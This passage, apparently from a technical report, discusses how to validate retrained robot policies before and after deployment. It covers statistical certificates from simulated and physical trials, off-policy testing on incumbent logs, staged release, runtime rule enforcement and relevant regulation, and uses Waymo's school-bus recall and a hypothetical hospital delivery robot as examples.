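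For every possible value μ of the real violation rate, the method starts with one euro and bets against that value. After physical trial *t*, with result *y*, the money changes from *M*<sub>t−1</sub> to

$$M_t(\mu) = M_{t-1}(\mu)\,\big[1+\lambda_t(\mu)\,(y_t-\mu)\big]$$

The stake λ is positive if the simulators predict a rate above μ and negative if they predict one below it. As in the earlier tests, a bet against the true rate is unlikely to reach 20 euros, so the method rules out every value whose bet does. The certificate runs from the lowest remaining value to the highest. Each stake must be set before anyone sees the result. Bets based on a bad simulator will then lose money and leave the certificate wide, but they can't make it invalid. The trials also don't need to be paired.

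With several simulators, the method averages their predictions and gives more weight to those that have predicted the physical results well. Suppose three simulators predict violation rates of 1%, 5% and 20% and start with equal weights. With a learning rate of 1, one clean physical trial raises the first simulator's weight from 33% to 60%. If the first trial contains a violation instead, the first simulator loses almost all its weight and needs about 30 clean trials to match the third's weight. Errors in the weights affect only the width of the certificate.

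Chen and Weng ran four kinds of test:

| Test | Source of the "real" results | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Known distributions | Random numbers | Synthetic |
| Following joystick commands | A Unitree G1 humanoid | Three MuJoCo versions of the robot, and synthetic ones |
| Reaching a target | Recorded runs of a wheeled robot with an arm | Synthetic |
| Recovering from a push | Recorded runs of a four-legged Unitree Go2 | Synthetic |

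Each synthetic simulator was just a probability distribution with its own mean and variance, and did not model a robot. One set had 756 of them. On average, the certificates were 51.6% narrower than those from other methods, but only about 10% narrower with ten or fewer trials. The three MuJoCo simulators did about as well overall as the much larger synthetic sets, though they helped sooner. This suggests that much of the gain came from better betting and relatively little from knowledge of the robot.

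### A limit for rare violations

A method that remains valid however bad the simulator is can't gain much from simulation when violations are rare. Suppose it gives a bound of 1% after 100 clean physical trials because the simulated results look good. A policy with a real violation rate just above 1% has about a 37% chance of producing 100 clean trials. If its simulated results looked equally good, the bound would be wrong about 37% of the time, rather than the 5% allowed at 95% confidence.

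Therefore, after *n* clean physical trials, no such method can report a lower bound than the exact one from the physical trials alone. *Physical AI* calculates that bound as 5.8% after 50 trials. Reaching 1% takes 299 clean trials, and reaching 0.1% takes 2,995. This limit applies to both SureSim and the betting certificates. They save physical trials on measures that vary a lot between trials, such as partial scores or tracking errors.

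To get below the limit, the hospital has to make an assumption about its simulator, for example that it reproduces at least two thirds of real violations. The real rate is then at most one and a half times the simulated rate, so 600 simulated trials without a violation bound it at about 0.75%, which is far better than adding 5 percentage points. But to test the assumption, the team would need physical violations to compare with the simulation, and the candidate may fail in a way that the simulator never reproduces.

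### Measuring the gap in centimetres

A physical trial without a violation can still be informative if the team records a measurement, such as how far from a patient the robot stopped. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) describes how to find a lower bound on a robot's performance in simulation, then use hardware tests to measure how much worse the physical robot does. The measured gap differed between environments. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) add the measured gap to the model, then design and check a controller against the adjusted model. They tried this on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots, and on a four-legged robot.

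The hospital could use the same idea with a dummy patient. Suppose that in 59 random physical tests, the robot stops at most 12 centimetres closer to the dummy than it did in simulation. By the formula for a clean batch, the difference then exceeds 12 centimetres in at most 5% of situations, with 95% confidence. The team could therefore require at least 12 centimetres of extra clearance in every simulated trial. This still leaves up to 5% of situations uncovered, and reducing that to 0.1% would take 2,995 tests. If the simulated robot always stops at least half a metre away, a collision would require a difference more than four times the largest measured so far. That is reassuring, but it is a bound only if the team can justify an assumption about how large the rarest differences are.

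A simulation-gap function lets the size of the gap depend on what the robot is doing. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, start with a grid of states, such as positions and headings. From each state they try every command, repeat it many times, and compare the average next state with the one their mathematical model predicts. They then fit a function *g* that lies above all the measured differences. In slightly simplified notation, the gap for state *x* and command *u* is at most

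$$\gamma(x,u) = g(x,u) + L\epsilon + \delta$$

The term δ allows for chance errors in the averages. The term *L*ε allows for states between grid points. Here, ε is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and *L* limits how quickly the difference can change with the state.

This calculation needs several regularity conditions:

- the states must lie within a bounded range;
- there must be a finite number of commands;
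- the random variation must have a known limit;
- the model, the simulator's average and the fitted function must all be Lipschitz continuous, so that a small change in the starting state can cause only a proportionately small change in the next one.

The last condition is hard to meet during contact, because a robot that just clears the corner of a bed and one that clips it may start a millimetre apart and end up in quite different places. The grid is also impractical with many variables. At 100 levels per variable, three variables need a million grid points and eight need 10<sup>16</sup>.

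Sangeerth and colleagues tested the method on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, and on a pendulum. An earlier controller that ignored random variation hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 TurtleBot runs, and the new one hit none. They give a probability of 95.95% that the average path avoids the obstacles, but individual runs can collide even when the average path is clear. The probability may also be too high, because the proof limits the chance of an error at each grid point separately, not the chance of at least one error across all of them. Most importantly for the hospital, they measured the gap between a mathematical model and a simulator, and they leave measuring it with real data to future work.

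### Testing a candidate on the incumbent's experience

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses real experience without letting the candidate policy act. Its method, Dejavu, uses recordings of the incumbent policy to estimate what the candidate would have caused. It uses importance sampling, but here the weights depend on the policies' actions rather than on how often scenarios occur.

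Suppose that when a patient approaches a certain crossing, the incumbent brakes 80% of the time and drives on 20%, while the candidate brakes 60% of the time and drives on 40%. Each recording where the incumbent drove on gets a weight of 0.4/0.2, or 2, and each one where it braked gets 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If 100 of 10,000 recordings contain a violation, all after the incumbent drove on, the candidate's estimated violation rate is 2 × 100/10,000, or 2%.

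A real trip involves many decisions, so the weights multiply. If *c*<sub>t</sub> is the cost at step *t*, such as 1 for a violation, the candidate's expected total cost is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c_t \prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}\right]$$

The average is over the incumbent's real trips. The fraction compares how likely the candidate and the incumbent were to take action *a*<sub>i</sub> in situation *s*<sub>i</sub>, and γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. Dejavu uses a betting method to put an upper bound on this cost, and adopts the candidate once the bound, plus an allowance for costs after the recording ends, is below a fixed limit. The team can check as often as it likes while new recordings arrive.

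Dejavu's guarantee covers an unlimited sequence of updates. Like the shrinking error budget for repeated gates, it divides one total error probability among all future tests, but when a candidate passes, the next test can reuse that test's share. This is valid because a safe candidate could not have produced a false pass, so its test used none of the share, and if the candidate was unsafe, the guarantee had already failed. In a long run of passes, each test can use about 65% of the total, whereas each test's share under the simpler schedule shrinks towards zero. When a candidate fails, the next one can start with the same recordings.

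The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The cost at each step has a known maximum.
- The multiplied weights never exceed a known ceiling. The method cuts off any that do, which can make the candidate look safer than it is.
- Nobody trains or selects the candidate using the current incumbent's real data or test results.
- The first policy is safe, or has passed a test of its own.
- The recorded trips are independent, and the environment doesn't change.

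The hospital's candidate violates the third assumption because its training data came from the incumbent's logs. To satisfy it, the team would have to train in simulation or set aside separate recordings for the test. The second assumption fails if the incumbent always brakes and the candidate sometimes drives on, because the recordings would not show what happens when the robot drives on. The last assumption fails if staff gradually learn to expect a faster robot.

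A poor simulator doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the team uses it only to train the candidate. It can still slow the test, since a candidate that exploits the simulator's errors will commit more real violations and need more data to pass, or never pass.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated benchmarks. A second simulator stood in for the real world, and the training simulator was deliberately too optimistic. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a runner had to stay below 3.21 metres per second. In PointGoal, a robot had to reach a target while avoiding 16 hazardous areas, and in IcyLake, an agent crossed a 4 × 4 grid with icy squares. Over 20 training runs per benchmark, Dejavu kept within its permitted 10% chance of ever adopting an unsafe policy and improved performance more than the other methods that stayed safe. HCPI, an older method that also tests candidates on recorded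 data, was safe but barely improved performance.

The main weakness is the amount of data needed. Dejavu had up to 10 million real steps on the first two benchmarks and a million on IcyLake. At ten steps a second, 10 million steps is about 12 days of continuous work, which a hospital robot could manage. But a strict limit on rare violations would need much more. Suppose the hospital wants a violation rate below 0.1%, the total cost of a trip is at most 1, and the weights can reach 10. Tangri and Calliess's formula then requires at least 60,000 recorded situations on average, even for a perfect candidate and with a 5% error rate. One robot would need over three years to record them, and a fleet of 20 would need about two months. Testing the candidate directly would take only 2,995 clean trials, but it would expose real patients to an unproven policy.

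### Choosing a method

| Method | Main assumption | Real trials needed | Rare violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added distance (Vincent and colleagues) | The real rate exceeds the simulated one by no more than an assumed amount | None for the calculation, but many to justify the amount | Only if the assumed amount is very small |
| Paired correction (Badithela and colleagues) | Pairs are a random sample of the simulated situations | 60 pairs in the main tests | Little benefit |
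| Betting certificates (Chen and Weng) | Physical trials are independent | Any number, but few give a wide interval | No better than the exact bound after clean trials |
| Simulation-gap functions (Sangeerth and colleagues) | Smooth behaviour and few variables | None so far, because the tests compared a model with a simulator | Unsuitable, because they cover only the average path |
| Dejavu (Tangri and Calliess) | The incumbent sometimes does whatever the candidate would do | None by the candidate, many by the incumbent | Possible with a large fleet |

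The hospital should use paired correction for frequent and mild violations, such as telling the waiting ward too late, because it can safely run 100 physical trials and the simulator may predict the results well. For collisions with patients, the exact bound from physical trials is simpler than paired correction and at least as tight. Dejavu is the most interesting alternative for collisions, but it needs a trial on a physical robot first.

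### When the physical trials are dangerous

A physical test that can expose a dangerous candidate will probably also let it do harm. A candidate with a true violation rate of 1% has a 95% chance of committing at least one violation in the 299 trials needed for a bound of 1%. Stopping at the first violation limits the harm to one patient but doesn't prevent it. The hospital should run the simulated gate first, and use substitutes for patients wherever a violation could injure someone.

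A dummy works well for testing whether the robot detects an obstacle and brakes in time. The recorded tests that Chen and Weng used had similar substitutes. The wheeled robot aimed at a reflector instead of pushing a peg into a hole, and a swinging pendulum struck the four-legged robot to imitate an accidental push. Such tests are easy to repeat, but a bound from trials with dummies applies to encounters with dummies, and it covers patients only if the team can argue that patients are no harder for the robot.

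The team can also run the robot slowly. At half speed, it needs about a quarter of the braking distance and hits with a quarter of the energy. Because of these differences, half-speed trials without violations give no bound on violations at full speed. The hospital could keep the candidate at half speed on the wards until it has more evidence, so that the robot works at the speed tested. It could also measure braking at several low speeds and compare the results with the simulator. If the simulator's error grows with speed, the team shouldn't trust it at full speed.

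In a supervised run, a member of staff walks beside the robot with a stop button. This protects people only if the supervisor has time to react. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 1.2 metres if the supervisor takes a second to press the button. After an intervention, nobody knows whether the robot would have stopped by itself. Discarding those trials removes the ones that looked most dangerous. Counting every intervention as a violation keeps the bound conservative, although a nervous supervisor may then cause a good candidate to fail.

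Another option is to test the encounter in two parts. In the first, volunteers walk past the robot while its wheels are locked, to test whether it detects them. In the second, the moving robot brakes for a dummy. If each part fails in at most 1% of trials, the combination fails in at most 2%, provided that the parts behave the same together as they do apart. They may not, because the robot's motion can blur camera images that would be clear if it were stationary.

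## What evidence is needed beyond the simulated gate?

Even a good combination of simulated and physical trials may not reveal everything a robot will do after release, when it meets people who never agreed to take part in a test. Waymo's driverless taxis are a well-documented example, because the company had to explain a faulty software release to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

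### Waymo's school-bus recall

In Texas, a driver who approaches a school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove on too soon. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of one such case. The car had stopped beside a bus, then steered around its front, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm.

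Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These did not cause the problem until the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and drove on to clear the way.

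Waymo broadly deployed this release in mid-September, and its field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. A company safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. In December it recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

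The Austin school district (Austin ISD, 2025) had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that updates were in place, though some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school-run hours until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, but Waymo did not agree. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests with two cars. Another two or three violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

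On 12 January 2026, a car passed a school bus for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives federal accident investigators' preliminary account. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was loading.

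NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents, so it is unclear whether the fix failed or other faults led to the same violation.

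### What the record shows about Waymo's testing

Waymo told the regulator that it deployed the fix "following successful validation". The recall report gives no method, number of trials or pass criterion for that validation, and it doesn't describe how Waymo tested the August release. In December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked the company for all relevant tests and simulations, the criteria it had applied, and the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus.

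That last number is needed as the denominator of the violation rate. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. But a gate would estimate the rate per encounter with a stopped bus, and the mileage doesn't show how many encounters there were.

Anything more about why testing didn't prevent the fault is inference. Waymo may have tested the August release with simulated school buses and still missed it. Because the cars usually stopped at first, a trial that ended once the car was stationary would have counted as a pass. The fault also appeared only when the software calculated that the car was in the way, which might never happen on a simulated street with little traffic or in a parking lot. Even 100 encounters in a parking lot without a violation would have ruled out only violation rates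 above 3%.

The hospital could make the same mistake with its delivery robot. If a trial ends when the robot has stopped for a patient, testers won't see whether it sets off again while the patient is still in front of it. The trial should continue until the patient has moved away and the robot has driven on.

In the January incident, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer, which a test of the driving software alone could not have revealed. If the hospital's robot can ask staff for advice, the team should test the robot and the staff together, including trials in which staff answer wrongly or late.

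### How a release changes the conditions of the test

Releasing a new policy can change how people behave around the robot, so the candidate may never work in the world in which the team tested it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, separate several versions of this effect. Let π be the incumbent, π′ the candidate, and *M*[π] the world as it is when π is in service. *J* is how well a policy performs in a given world. The candidate's improvement then has two possible values:

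$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = J(\pi'; M[\pi]) - J(\pi; M[\pi])$$

$$\Delta_{\text{actor}} = J(\pi'; M[\pi']) - J(\pi; M[\pi])$$

The direct improvement compares both policies in surroundings that behave as they did under the incumbent, much as a replay of old logs does. The actor improvement includes how the surroundings respond to the candidate. A nurse might step back, for instance, when she sees the robot coming faster. Wang and colleagues also define a strategic improvement, which includes changes in the strategies of other people or machines. After a few weeks, staff might learn that the new robot rarely gives way and start pushing beds along another corridor.

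A release can also change how often the robot meets people. Suppose the candidate commits 10% fewer violations per sensitive situation, but it moves faster, so it makes more deliveries and encounters 20% more of these situations a day. Violations per day then rise by 8%, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. A gate that compares only violation rates per trial would count this candidate as an improvement.

### Does an improvement survive deployment?

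Wang and colleagues use the term Improvement Fidelity for how well improvements on a cheap test, such as a simulation, match improvements after deployment. They write the improvement on the cheap test as Δ<sub>V</sub> and the improvement after deployment as Δ<sub>*</sub>. One of their measures is the reversal rate, the share of apparent improvements that turn out to make things worse:

$$\text{reversal rate} = \Pr(\Delta_* < 0 \mid \Delta_V > 0)$$

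The probability covers only the updates that retraining proposes, so a simulator can rank policies almost perfectly overall and still be wrong about every proposed update. Suppose 100 policies have evenly spaced true scores, and the simulator ranks them all correctly except for two neighbours, which it swaps. The rank correlation between simulated and true scores is 0.99999. But if retraining always proposes replacing the better of those two with the worse, the simulator approves every time and the reversal rate is 100%.

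Real retraining tends to have a similar problem to this extreme mathematical construction. Successive versions of a policy usually perform about equally well, so a small error in the simulator can reverse their order. Wang and colleagues prove that if the simulator's error is at most ε for every policy, its error in measuring an improvement is at most 2ε. If the hospital's simulator were accurate to within 3 percentage points for every policy, a simulated gain of more than 6 points would have to be a real gain, but a smaller one might be a real loss.

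Experiments with simulated games show how much the response of others can matter. In Leduc, a simplified form of poker, 2.5% of apparent improvements were reversals when the opponent adapted for one step, compared with 51.7% after eight steps. The experiments also covered 90 choices among updates in Leduc, a second simplified poker game and a multi-player simulation called Melting Pot. In 51 of those choices, none of the options that looked best on the simple test before deployment was among the best afterward.

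Wang and colleagues then developed PIVOT-KG, a method for choosing which candidates get the few realistic tests a team can run. It uses earlier pairs of results, one from a realistic test and one from a test that takes fewer resources, to estimate how much the second kind of score usually needs correcting. It then tests the candidate whose result is most likely to improve the final choice, relative to the resources the test takes. They measured regret, the difference in performance between the best available option, including no update, and the one chosen.

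They tried the method in two driving simulators, HighwayEnv and MetaDrive. The table gives the main HighwayEnv comparisons with choosing the candidates to test at random:

| HighwayEnv experiment | Realistic tests per choice | Regret with random testing | Regret with PIVOT-KG | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.0422 | 0.0374 | 0.0049 (−0.0088 to 0.0199) |
| Repeat with new scenarios | 2 | 0.0254 | 0.0261 | −0.0006 (−0.0143 to 0.0145) |
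| Redesign with eight candidates | 4 | 0.0435 | 0.0055 | 0.0380 (0.0300 to 0.0474) |

Only the redesign gave a clear result. In the original experiment, PIVOT-KG did worse than random testing when it had just one realistic test per choice. In MetaDrive, PIVOT-KG's choices performed 1.89 units better on average, but the 95% interval ran from −1.29 to 5.49, so that result was also inconclusive.

These experiments are weak evidence that the method works as a safety tool. The eight candidates in the redesign were fixed driving manoeuvres, each performed early or late, rather than retrained policies, and the "deployment" in every experiment was a simulation. The reversals in poker are more relevant to the hospital, because they suggest that a short trial can approve an update that fails once others have had time to adapt.

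### Staged release for the hospital robot

The hospital can gather evidence about the real wards without installing the candidate policy on all its robots at once. Suppose it has 20 robots and each encounters 50 sensitive situations a day.

| Stage | Who controls the robots | What the team can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The incumbent, while the candidate computes what it would do | Where the two policies disagree on real sensor readings |
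| Supervised trials | The candidate, with a member of staff beside it | How people first react to it |
| Limited release | The candidate on two robots, the incumbent on 18 | How often violations occur in ordinary work |
| Fleet release | The candidate, on more robots every few weeks | How staff and patients adapt |

In shadow running, the candidate policy's commands never reach the wheels, so it can't hurt anyone. Twenty robots produce 1,000 sensitive situations a day. If the two policies disagree in 2% of them, the team has a manageable 20 cases a day to review. If running both policies would slow down the robot's computer, the team can run the candidate on the recordings overnight instead.

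Shadow running could plausibly have revealed a fault like Waymo's. While the old software kept a car waiting beside a school bus, the log would have shown the new software issuing a command to drive on. It isn't clear from the recall report whether Waymo did anything like this. But the old software still controls the robot during shadow running, so this stage can't show how people would react to the new software's behaviour.

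In supervised trials, the candidate policy controls the robot. Supervisors' interventions make the results hard to interpret, so these trials are better for noticing unexpected reactions than for estimating a violation rate. The team could start on a quiet ward in the daytime and try busy corridors and night shifts before removing the supervisors.

Two unsupervised robots then meet about 3,000 sensitive situations in 30 days. If they commit no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1%, but this applies only to the wards and weeks of the trial. If the candidate's true rate is 0.5%, two robots would commit one violation every two days on average, while a fleet of 20 would commit five a day. The other 18 robots should work on the same wards at the same time, because otherwise a flu outbreak, for example, could make the candidate look worse than it is.

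A limited release can't show how staff will behave once most robots are faster. While 18 of the 20 robots still hesitate at crossings, staff will expect every robot to hesitate. Their habits will change only when faster robots are the majority, so the team has to keep watching after the fleet release. It could expand from two robots to five, ten and then 20, waiting several weeks each time.

The calculations also assume that someone notices every violation. In Austin, cameras on school buses and tickets from the district's police provided evidence that didn't depend on Waymo's monitoring. The hospital should give patients and ward staff a way to report violations to someone outside the team that trained the robot.

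### When to stop, and what to go back to

The team should write the stopping rules before the first stage. The rules could return all robots to the incumbent policy immediately after any contact with a patient or entry into the isolation area, while a few late messages to waiting wards might only delay the next stage. The person on duty must be able to stop the release without asking the team that built the candidate, which may be inclined to explain the incident away.

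A rollback works only if the hospital has kept everything the previous policy needs, including its calibration and the settings of the surrounding software. The team should rehearse the switch before release. Even then, a rollback doesn't restore people's habits. Staff used to a brisk robot may walk closely behind one that brakes at every crossing.

If the incumbent has the same fault or isn't available, the hospital can restrict where and when the robot works. Waymo took interim measures for two later faults. On faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, and Waymo applied an interim remedy to every affected car, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In June 2026, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,871 vehicles whose software might drive them into closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo had changed the scope of its operations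 while it developed a remedy.

For the school-bus fault, Waymo relied on the software update and kept its cars running during school hours. The recall report doesn't mention returning to the software from before August or give a reason for not doing so. Going back might have reintroduced older faults, so it was not necessarily the better choice. But pausing the cars for a few hours a day would have protected children in Austin whatever caused the violations, while the update addressed only the causes Waymo had found.

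A corrected policy is also a new candidate and needs to pass the gate like any other. Waymo's November release combined the fix with other changes to the cars' behavior around school buses. Combining changes can save time, but it makes a later problem harder to trace. The hospital should release an urgent correction on its own where it can.

### Enforcing rules while the robot works

A staged release limits how many people are exposed to a bad policy, but it doesn't interrupt a violation in progress. Runtime enforcement is meant to do so, using a separate program that monitors the robot and changes its behaviour when it is about to break a rule. De Sanctis and colleagues built such a program, SLEEC@run.time, for their rehabilitation robot, using the kind of written rules that a gate can also use as an oracle.

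The program repeatedly monitors the robot and its surroundings, determines which rules apply, plans a response and carries it out, using a formal model of the rules throughout. Each rule can include a deadline, a fallback and a scope, such as mealtimes or training sessions. For example, the hospital robot might have to tell the waiting ward about a delay within one minute, or otherwise alert the dispatcher.

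De Sanctis and colleagues evaluated the program in simulation and on a real robot. They report that it effectively kept the robot's behaviour within the rules and added negligible computing time. They also found the rules easy to modify. The program is useful for a robot that is often retrained, because the rules are separate from the policy's weights, so retraining can't erase them.

The enforcement program can enforce only written rules. De Sanctis and colleagues, for example, leave severe physical problems during exercise to the robot's ordinary program, outside the rules. The enforcement program also can't respond to a patient whom the robot's sensors have missed. However quickly it calculates, the robot still needs distance to brake, so if the policy drives too fast towards a blind corner, the program may detect the danger too late to stop.

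In Waymo's case, a separate rule to stay stopped while the stop arm is out could have overridden the software's attempt to clear the way for the bus. But the rule would depend on correct information about whether the bus's signals were active, and the remote assistant got that wrong in January.

Enforcement can also hide a decline in the policy. Suppose the program intervenes in 30 of the candidate's 600 trials and three of the incumbent's, and prevents a violation each time. Both policies finish with zero violations, but if the program failed in 1% of the cases where it was needed, the candidate would commit ten times as many violations as the incumbent. The gate should therefore limit interventions as well as violations, and the hospital should keep counting them after release.

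### What the law requires when a policy changes

Legal duties after a change depend on the robot's type and where it works. The closest legal counterpart to an adoption gate is the predetermined change control plan, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medical devices. In the plan, the manufacturer describes its intended changes, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make changes that stay within the plan without a new submission for each one. Such a plan can cover a surgical robot or a powered exoskeleton, but a robot that only carries linen and samples wouldn't normally be a medical device.

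In the European Union, the hospital's delivery robot would usually count as machinery. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is less clear whether this phrase covers a policy that changes only when engineers retrain it. The requirement also may not apply if a conventional laser scanner, rather than the learned policy, stops the robot whenever someone is too close.

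The regulation also covers substantial modifications, including digital ones. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. This could include a hospital that retrains its robots without the manufacturer.

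The EU AI Act has its own definition of substantial modification for high-risk AI systems. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the initial conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. The provider then needs a new assessment. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment don't count as substantial. The Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products do not apply yet, and whether they will apply to a particular robot depends on its function and on the product law that covers it.

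The United Nations' approach to assessing automated road vehicles combines simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes, and reporting from vehicles in service. It is meant for authorities that approve vehicles before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA acts mainly through investigations and recalls, so Waymo didn't need its approval before releasing the August software. The hospital could combine the same kinds of evidence for its corridor robot, even though the UN approach doesn't apply to it, because each method can reveal faults that the others miss.

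These rules give an approver little help in judging ethical conduct, such as whether a robot divides its time fairly among wards. In the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, the entry on ethical issues in approval still read "to be determined".

### How much remaining risk is acceptable?

No combination of these measures can exclude every violation. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) starts from the premise that incidents in which an AI system departs from what people want cannot be eliminated, and argues that the remaining risk must therefore be limited, justified and open to revision.

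In Austin, the school district and Waymo disagreed about this. The district wanted a guarantee that Waymo's cars would obey the law. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Its safety chief also said that Waymo's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

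The district's demand is understandable, but no amount of testing can provide such a guarantee. The comparison with human drivers is reasonable up to a point, since banning robots that are safer than people could lead to more injuries. But a good record with pedestrians in general doesn't show that the cars are safe around school buses. An official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas the Waymo cars "were not learning". The same fault can affect thousands of cars until the company finds the cause, although a successful update can then correct them all at once.

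The hospital needs more than a maximum violation rate to limit the risk. It could also keep some of the trial restrictions on wards and speed after the fleet release. To justify the remaining risk, it should show that the patients who bear it also benefit. Faster deliveries may help a patient waiting for blood but do little for someone who only shares a corridor with the robot. To keep the decision open to revision, the hospital could have approval expire after six months, or after any injury, unless a group that includes patients renews it.

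### Could simulation be enough for low-risk updates?

There is a good case against demanding all of this evidence for every update. Delaying a safer policy can cause harm. Suppose the incumbent commits violations in 1% of sensitive situations and the candidate in 0.5%. During a 30-day limited release, the 18 robots still running the incumbent will commit about 135 more violations than they would have with the candidate. Staff time is also limited, and a team that must supervise every trivial update may supervise the dangerous ones less carefully.

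The hospital doesn't know beforehand which candidates are better. If a candidate's true violation rate is 2%, releasing it to the whole fleet at once adds about ten violations a day until someone notices. Whether staged release is worth the delay depends on how often retraining produces bad candidates, how well the simulated gate detects them, and how serious the violations are.

Relying on simulation alone seems reasonable when the update can't affect anything dangerous, the hospital can reverse it immediately, and earlier comparisons show that the simulator predicts this type of behaviour well. A change to the program that chooses between two equally urgent calls might qualify if that program is separate from the policy that moves the robot. A mistake would then cause a delay that staff could see and correct.

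The team shouldn't classify an update by what it is supposed to improve. Waymo's August release changed how the software predicted other road users, and as a result cars drove past school buses. Retraining a single neural network is more likely to cause such side effects because all its behaviours share the same weights. Even if the hospital retrains its robot only to line up better with the lift doors, the new policy may behave differently around patients, so simulation alone wouldn't be enough.
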